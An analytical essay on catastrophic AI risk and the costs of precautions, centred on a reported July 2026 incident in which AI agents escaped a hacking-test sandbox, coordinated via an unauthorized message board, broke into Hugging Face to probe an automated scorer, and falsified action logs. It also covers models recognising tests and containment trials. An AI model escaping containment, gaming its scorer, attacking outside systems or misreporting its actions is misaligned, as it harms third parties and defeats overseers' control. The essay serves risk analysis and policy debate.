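Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model can perform part of an attack, at least in the company's own tests, but not who will get to use the model or how much damage they could do. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may mean only that its tests weren't good enough to show safety, whereas the September announcement was a positive finding.

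OpenAI also made this finding about its own product. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that frightening claims about the power of AI can also serve as advertising, and notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore have reason to check the claim. But the designation obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before release, so the company had some reason not to exaggerate.

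The last step, from a cyberattack to mass deaths, is the least certain. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988. It accidentally disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly 10% of the internet at the time, but it did not harm people. An attack today could reach hospitals and power grids, but it is much less clear how it would kill people on the scale of a pandemic, because that depends on how long the failures last and how well people cope.

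### How people might lose control

People can lose control of an AI without anyone intending harm. In Bengio's account, this begins because it is hard to write down everything a system must not do. Suppose developers give an AI a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the AI can easily reach the goal within the rules, but if the goal is hard, a system that searches widely for solutions may find one that follows the letter of the rules and defeats their purpose, as a team of lawyers might find a loophole in a tax code.

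Some intermediate aims, such as gaining more access to computers or avoiding being switched off, are useful for almost any goal. A system might also take control of the process that scores or rewards it, and it would then have a reason to stop people from undoing the change. Bengio adds that an AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and so speed up the development of even more capable systems. Bommasani and colleagues report a lot of uncertainty about how much AI companies will speed up this development by using their own models.

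Until recently, most of the evidence for these steps came from small experiments. In July 2026, several of these steps happened together and affected outside companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model it did not intend to release. To measure their full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It ran the models in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents got past those controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13.

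Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

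The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. The agents found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. Agents described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the others. This is close to what Bengio had described, because the agents could not reach their goal within the rules and tried to tamper with the scoring.

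About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of an agent's actions. The falsifications were small trials aimed at the scorer, though they could also have misled a person. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. They took no payment, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from what they wrote. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

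OpenAI's first announcement, on July 21, led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the cases to a "configuration error" that gave the models internet access. They are weaker evidence about escaping control, because the models didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

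| Step toward losing control | Observed so far? |
|---|---|
| A system pursues a result its makers did not intend | Yes; OpenAI says all leading language models do this at times |
| It gets around the limits on it | Yes, in the July attack |
| It hides what it is doing | On a small scale, to fool an automated scorer |
| It keeps running after its makers try to stop it | Not in July; OpenAI shut the models down, though it took until July 29 to find one remaining version |
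| It can overpower people or do without them | No |

Unlike engineers studying a pipe break, AI researchers can't yet calculate whether a system that has taken the first three of these steps would take the last two.

### Precursor or badly run test?

Many security specialists saw the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary failure. Klonick, writing a month before the full reports came out, argued that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment. She wrote that the models escaped "because someone left the door open." Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, said very basic engineering practices could have prevented it. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, found the episode disconcerting but treated it as an upper bound, because the models were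 running without the safeguards that customers' models have.

Newport went further in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, arguing that there was no rogue agent, since systems in this test exist to get around restrictions and break into servers. The later reports make that hard to accept. The test asked each agent to exploit a particular software flaw, not to recruit other agents, deceive the scorer or attack an outside company.

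People who worry about losing control of AI saw the Hugging Face incident as a precursor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. Klonick, who rejects that framing, concedes that safety researchers had warned of this kind of event for years while others dismissed it as speculation. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing itself was normal. He thinks the models are now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

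OpenAI's account of the attack supports both sides. The company described it as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the systems around them fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But OpenAI also found a cause in training, where models had earned rewards for cheating and for probing the computers they ran on. Both behaviors became more common as training continued.

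Poor containment therefore explains why the agents got out, and training helps explain why they tried. A better-sealed test environment would fix only the first problem. OpenAI may have made progress on the second. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, the company later gave models difficult tasks to see whether they would go after prohibited systems. Astra stayed within its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of comparable tests. Better training may have removed the tendency, or Astra may have recognized the test. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models often can. On present evidence, the attack looks like a real precursor for the early steps of losing control, but it doesn't show whether the later steps are likely.

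### Why counting incidents doesn't give a probability

It would help to know how many incidents like this to expect for every catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate this for asteroids from the size-frequency relation, because they can check the relation at many sizes and because a small impact doesn't change the chance of a large one. Researchers can't check such a relation at many sizes of AI incident, and a small incident can change the chance of a large one.

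Even counting incidents is hard. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or 700, since the agents drew one another in. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* counts six affected runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic found these only because it searched for them, so a company that searches harder will report more incidents. The rate for one model may also not apply to the next, which will have different abilities and training. And companies try to fix whatever went wrong, so an incident can make a similar one less likely.

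Even a perfect count of AI incidents wouldn't show how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose AI incidents that cost at least $1 million happened 100 times a year. If their number fell tenfold with every tenfold rise in cost, one costing at least $1 trillion would happen about once in 10,000 years. If it fell only threefold each time, one would happen about every seven years. We can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody has seen a large AI incident. A catastrophe might not fit either pattern, because it would need steps that the small incidents don't include, such as a system that keeps running after its makers try to stop it.

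METR wants independent investigators to find out which training produced the behavior and whether an agent would have done something worse under other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This information would be more useful than a tally, and the answer to the second question would bear directly on the missing steps.

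### Would there be a warning?

Some skeptics think it is safe to wait because people would see an extinction coming. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider how one species has wiped out another: by taking its resources, hunting it, or ruining its environment. They argue that AI can't do the first while it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could manage without them only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could intervene at each of those steps. Killing people directly would require control of weapons of mass destruction, which they think governments should never hand over. They add that people have to build the data centers.

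The argument covers only a superintelligent AI acting on its own. Richards and colleagues accept that people could misuse much weaker AI to kill millions, and the checkpoints offer no protection against that. They also consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose working on the manipulation that AI already makes possible, which is sensible but doesn't show that anyone would notice more skillful manipulation. Bengio doubts that a lack of capable robots would hold an AI back for long, because an AI with the skills of a robotics researcher could speed up robotics research too.

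Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, expect warnings to help less. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any smaller disaster would probably come from a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might respond that they needed to build better AI quickly for defense. People also get used to gradual change, so an AI's escape attempt that is slightly more competent than the last one gets little attention.

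Yudkowsky and Soares add that people need some understanding of a machine to learn from its failures. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable causes to particular parts and redesign the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, they write, its makers mostly retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

The events of 2026 partly support them, since OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and misread them. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and by the end of the month some had gained internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue. In early July they discovered that agents had taken over a shared internal system. They closed the gaps they knew of and resumed the tests on July 7, the day before agents reached the internet again. Axios'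 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. The NRC had likewise missed warnings before Three Mile Island.

The reaction afterward fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view less well. In August 2025 they called the response to earlier warning signs "a collective shrug". This time OpenAI paused some of its training and traced part of the behavior to how it had rewarded its models. Two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act the day after the first announcement. Klonick thinks a kill switch is the wrong remedy because it treats the problem as an overpowerful machine rather than a careless company. If she is right, the bill's sponsors were drawing the wrong lesson from a warning, much as Yudkowsky and Soares feared.

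The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe would be easier to notice than messages between software agents, because a fully automated mine or chip factory is hard to hide. But they come late in the sequence. If an AI escaped its makers' control before machines ran the factories, people would get the warning when they could no longer switch it off.

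## Do AI precautions work, and what do they cost?

People may miss or misread the warnings of an AI catastrophe, so some protection has to be ready beforehand. The options range from a small government office that tests models to an international halt in development, and different people would bear the costs of each.

| Precaution | Main cost | Who pays | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, tests of models, incident reports | Staff, computing time, paperwork | Taxpayers and AI companies | Telescope survey |
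| Outside audits and security rules | Engineering and slower work | AI companies and their customers | Reactor licensing |
| Limits on release | Lost uses of the model | Users, and companies that build on it | Reactor licensing at its strictest |
| Pauses in development | Later arrival of better AI | AI companies first, then nearly everyone | Leaving the collider switched off |

Testing AI models, like surveying the sky for asteroids, looks for danger without forbidding anything. Once astronomers rule out a collision with an asteroid, they can usually stop worrying about it for a century. But researchers can infer little about the next AI model from a clean test of the current one, so they have to start again with each new model, and the cost recurs as it does with vaccines that expire.

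Audits and security rules are closer to reactor licensing. A company must show that it meets a standard before going ahead, and must pay to fix whatever falls short. As with reactors, nobody can predict the total cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an early figure from OpenAI, which estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

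Limits on release put much of the burden on people who did nothing to create the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. They doubt that a government could persuade the people who benefit from these models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

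### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, sets out the fullest plan for the cheapest group of precautions. It lists 15 aims for rules that would produce information about AI whatever its risks turn out to be. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study the results. In February 2025 the three researchers credited the European Union with meeting nine of the 15 aims in full and the United States with meeting one, by having an institute for testing AI.

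Casper and colleagues want the rules to be compulsory because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. An injured customer's lawyer can use an internal memo in court, and they quote a legal guide that warns businesses of this risk. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may mean to help, but the email could later implicate the company. Under a voluntary system, the companies with the most to hide would probably report less than others.

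Some developers object that 15 requirements are too many. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to meet the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This answer is strong for OpenAI or Google but weaker for a small competitor. Another objection is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't avoid learning about the products it uses.

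The history of nuclear regulation partly supports the second objection, since regulators kept ordering upgrades as they learned more about reactors. But Three Mile Island showed that it is dangerous not to collect reports of malfunctions.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

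Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and counts only the people alive now. Suppose a country spends a share *s* of its GDP on safety every year for *T* years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. His formula for the remaining risk can be written as

*δ* = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)ˢᵀ].

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of the removable part that spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones looks for the value of *s* at which another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as a dollar of consumption.

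In his main case the risk is 1%, money could remove half of it, a year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, and the danger comes in ten years. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year, or about $4.6 trillion for the United States. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the main case | Recommended share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
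| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

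The percentages look too high by Jones's own figures, because people would be spending more to remove a third of the risk than removing all of it is worth to them. After allowing for the ten-year wait, he values the rest of a typical person's life at about 120 years of consumption, and his model treats consumption as equal to GDP. Removing the whole 1% risk would therefore be worth 1.2 years' GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, and it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

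The March 2025 version of the model seems to measure spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the main case returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, the risk over the decade would have to exceed about 2.4% for any spending to pay for itself.

The case for spending becomes strong again if the money reduces risk more than Jones assumed. In his main case, he makes the pessimistic assumption that spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would eliminate half of the removable risk. If it eliminated 99%, the optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 2% of GDP a year, even at a 1% risk. The result therefore depends heavily on *ξ*, the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and nobody has any data on it.

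Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid this difficulty by asking what people would pay to remove the risk entirely. They find that even at a 1% risk, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. They describe 1% as the bottom of the range among AI experts, but a quarter of those in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 0.25% or less. No available precaution offers complete protection, so their figure is an upper limit on what a real one could be worth.

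### Chevalier's comparison with asteroids

Governments have never spent close to these sums on reducing a risk of extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the danger from AI. But she doubts that people will pay for it, and she uses asteroid defense to estimate how much they have been willing to pay so far.

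She starts with two yearly probabilities from a US government plan, 1 in 700,000 for an impact that might end civilization and 1 in 20,000 for one that causes mass casualties locally. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she puts the yearly risk of an impact "fatal to the US or a substantial part of it" at

1/700,000 + (2% × 1/20,000) ≈ 2.4 in a million.

She guesses that American spending since 2015 has halved this risk. Over ten years that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000, or about 4,100 expected deaths avoided among 340 million people. She puts the total cost, generously, at $3 billion. That is roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

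Chevalier wrongly treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed every American, because she adds the two probabilities and multiplies the sum by the whole population. Without the city-size strikes, the spending avoids about 2,400 expected deaths, and the implied value of a life rises to about $1.2 million. Including them with a realistic toll makes almost no difference, since strikes that killed a million Americans each would add only about five expected deaths over the decade. Her conclusion still holds, because $1.2 million is less than a sixth of the benchmark.

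Her guess that the spending halved the risk matters more. Astronomers had already found 90% of the kilometer-size asteroids by the end of 2010, and a spacecraft like DART could hardly move one that large. If the spending since 2015 removed only a tenth of the risk from large impacts, the implied value would be about $6.2 million, close to the benchmark. But the protection will last longer than ten years and covers the whole world, and both facts lower the implied value. Counting everyone on Earth would divide any of these values by more than 20.

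The United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defense, and everyone else is protected for free, which economists call free riding. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do this work, so public opposition doesn't explain the low spending. She suggests that people put little pressure on politicians to spend more because they find small probabilities hard to judge.

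Free riding could be worse with AI than with asteroids, because a country that ignores AI safety may gain business from one that doesn't, while nobody profits from ignoring an asteroid. Chevalier warns that if rich countries restrain their developers, others may respond by taking more risks. She also notes that the US government maintained its planetary defense budget for 2026 while cutting its spending on AI risk. The asteroid precedent therefore helps show that a precaution against an unseen catastrophe can be justified, but it gives little reason to expect governments to pay for an expensive one.

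### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought most of this effort was premature. In June 2023 he compared it to asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, according to Fortune (2023). He explained that nobody had built a turbojet by then, just as nobody had yet built AI as capable as a human. He also told the Financial Times that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before they existed, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*. He told TIME that airliners took decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering to become very safe.

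The history of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, supports his view. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, killing all 56 people aboard. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside it thousands of times, and found that the metal had cracked from fatigue. A safety committee in 1930 probably could not have helped prevent these crashes.

But engineers could learn from the Comet because each crash killed a few dozen people and left everyone else free to investigate. LeCun assumes AI accidents will be similar. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he accepts that getting the engineering slightly wrong may hurt some people "but will not wipe out humanity". People who fear losing control of AI think such a mistake could wipe out humanity, so they won't find the comparison persuasive. Even the early reactor industry, which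 also had to learn from experience, built strong containment before it had finished testing its emergency cooling.

LeCun had made related arguments years before. In 2016 he wrote that an AI apocalypse would take "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a 1,000-horsepower car with no brakes, and that the risk, if there was any, was decades away. Muehlhauser (2016), a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answered both points in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He agreed that the danger was probably decades off, and said that he and others had always said so. The concern, he wrote, was about a system that harms people incidentally while pursuing some other goal. LeCun seemed to think people feared a malevolent machine, but Muehlhauser knew of no one who did. This reply doesn't answer the turbojet argument, which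 came seven years later, but it affects how engineers should prepare, because a machine could cause harm as a side effect even if no one built it for conquest.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is also relevant to LeCun's remark about stupid mistakes. It didn't lead to a catastrophe, but it showed that a leading company can make several mistakes at once.

LeCun can fairly argue that today's systems aren't the ones that matter. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he still sees no path to human-level intelligence through language models. If he is right, engineers may learn as little about later systems from safety tests on these models as they would have learned about jets from tests on propeller engines. But the tests would still be useful for the models people already have. LeCun himself said, at an event described by Brown University (2026), that producing actions without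 being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

### What developers can test now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and uses several layers of protection in case one fails. Like the emergency cooling tests, these trials let engineers find faults before they cause an accident. But models, unlike a reactor's decay heat, can become more inventive, so the next one may find a way out that none of the current ones found.

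Tests of what a model tends to do are harder to interpret, since the model may recognize the test and behave well until it is over. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on training to prevent harm and so depends heavily on restricting what its models can access.

A safety case is an attempt to put such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Other dangerous industries have used safety cases for years. An argument that a model can't escape, for example, might rest on the claims that the network blocks every outside connection, that monitors would notice an attempt and that staff could stop the model in time. A reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each claim and look for a single fault that would defeat all three.

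In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of the most advanced kind. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several checks in OpenAI's guidelines. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

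These checks might have helped in the summer, when staff saw a security alert and let the hacking test continue. But the people who hold the veto work for the company that wants to finish the training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to foresee. An AI developer can write a similar argument, but will have to use judgment for many branches of the fault tree where a nuclear engineer could use a measured failure rate.

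### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Later that year the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. So a leading developer accepted the most expensive kind of precaution, at least briefly and on its own terms, although no AI catastrophe had happened.

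A skeptic can correctly answer that OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Much of the funding for asteroid work also came after some vivid event. But the break-in killed no one, so the pause fits the strong form of the skeptic's rule only if "harm of its kind" includes a computer break-in.

A company that pauses alone also falls behind its competitors, which is Chevalier's free-rider problem among companies instead of countries. OpenAI has since called for shared limits, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing the next threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

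Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar appeal in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, but it couldn't do the same with the other two steps because they depend on its rivals.

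Slowing AI development makes AI safer only if researchers learn more about safety before each gain in ability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes the danger that builds up every month a capable model is in use from the danger that comes with each gain in ability. On its own, a slower pace adds months of exposure to the first danger and does not reduce the second. Amodei likewise wants to spend the extra time on safety research.

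Gan also models who should give up computing power so that safety researchers can have more. Taking it from customers means they get less service now, while taking it from the research that makes models more capable delays better models for everyone. The better choice depends on what happens when that research ends. If its computers can immediately switch to serving customers, delay does more harm, and customers should give up some service now. If they can't, delay does less harm, and some of the computing power should come from that research too.

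In one scenario, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over a year and a half, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. Gan based the scenario on other people's judgments about risk, so these figures illustrate the trade-offs but don't establish how much the precautions would reduce the risk in practice.

### Policies for people who disagree about the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Better computer security would qualify because ordinary criminals attack computers too, and preparing for AI's effect on jobs would also qualify. But the same rule would have excluded much of the smallpox vaccine stockpile. Until mpox spread in 2022, that stock had little use except against a disease that no longer existed. A reader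 commenting on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. A measure can pass this test and still be far too weak if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the danger.

Other researchers have looked for common ground by asking for stronger evidence only when a policy commits the government to more. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article by 17 authors that took this position, but found its four recommended milestones too vague to act on. Several of the 17 later helped propose more specific measures, including tests before release, public reporting and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides now agree on many of the less demanding measures, but they may still disagree about what evidence would justify more demanding ones.

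Lawmakers have mostly chosen less restrictive precautions. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get approval before training or releasing a model. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

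The break-even formula shows why it is easier to agree on cheap measures. It works for a one-time investment if *p* is the total probability of the catastrophe over the period the investment affects. Take the loss as 340 million American lives at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose that a program of testing and incident reporting costs $3 billion over ten years, the same as Chevalier's estimate for asteroid defense. Suppose also that a one-year pause would delay benefits worth 1% of GDP, or $290 billion. Each precaution is worth its cost if the chance of extinction from AI this century is above the figure shown:

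| Share of the risk removed | Testing and reporting, $3 billion | One-year pause, $290 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0009% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 9% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. At either figure, the testing program is worth its cost even if it removes only a thousandth of the risk. Whether the pause is worth its cost depends on how much of the risk it removes. Both groups should favor it if it removes a tenth, only the AI experts should if it removes a hundredth, and neither should if it removes a thousandth. A pause by one company while its rivals carry on might remove less than a thousandth.

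The $290 billion may also be too low, because better AI could save lives as well as make money. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it reduced deaths from other causes. Suppose a one-year delay in new treatments would lead to 100,000 more American deaths. Valuing each life at $10 million adds $1 trillion to the cost of the pause. If the pause removes 1% of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 0.9% to 3.8%, which is above the AI experts' median too.
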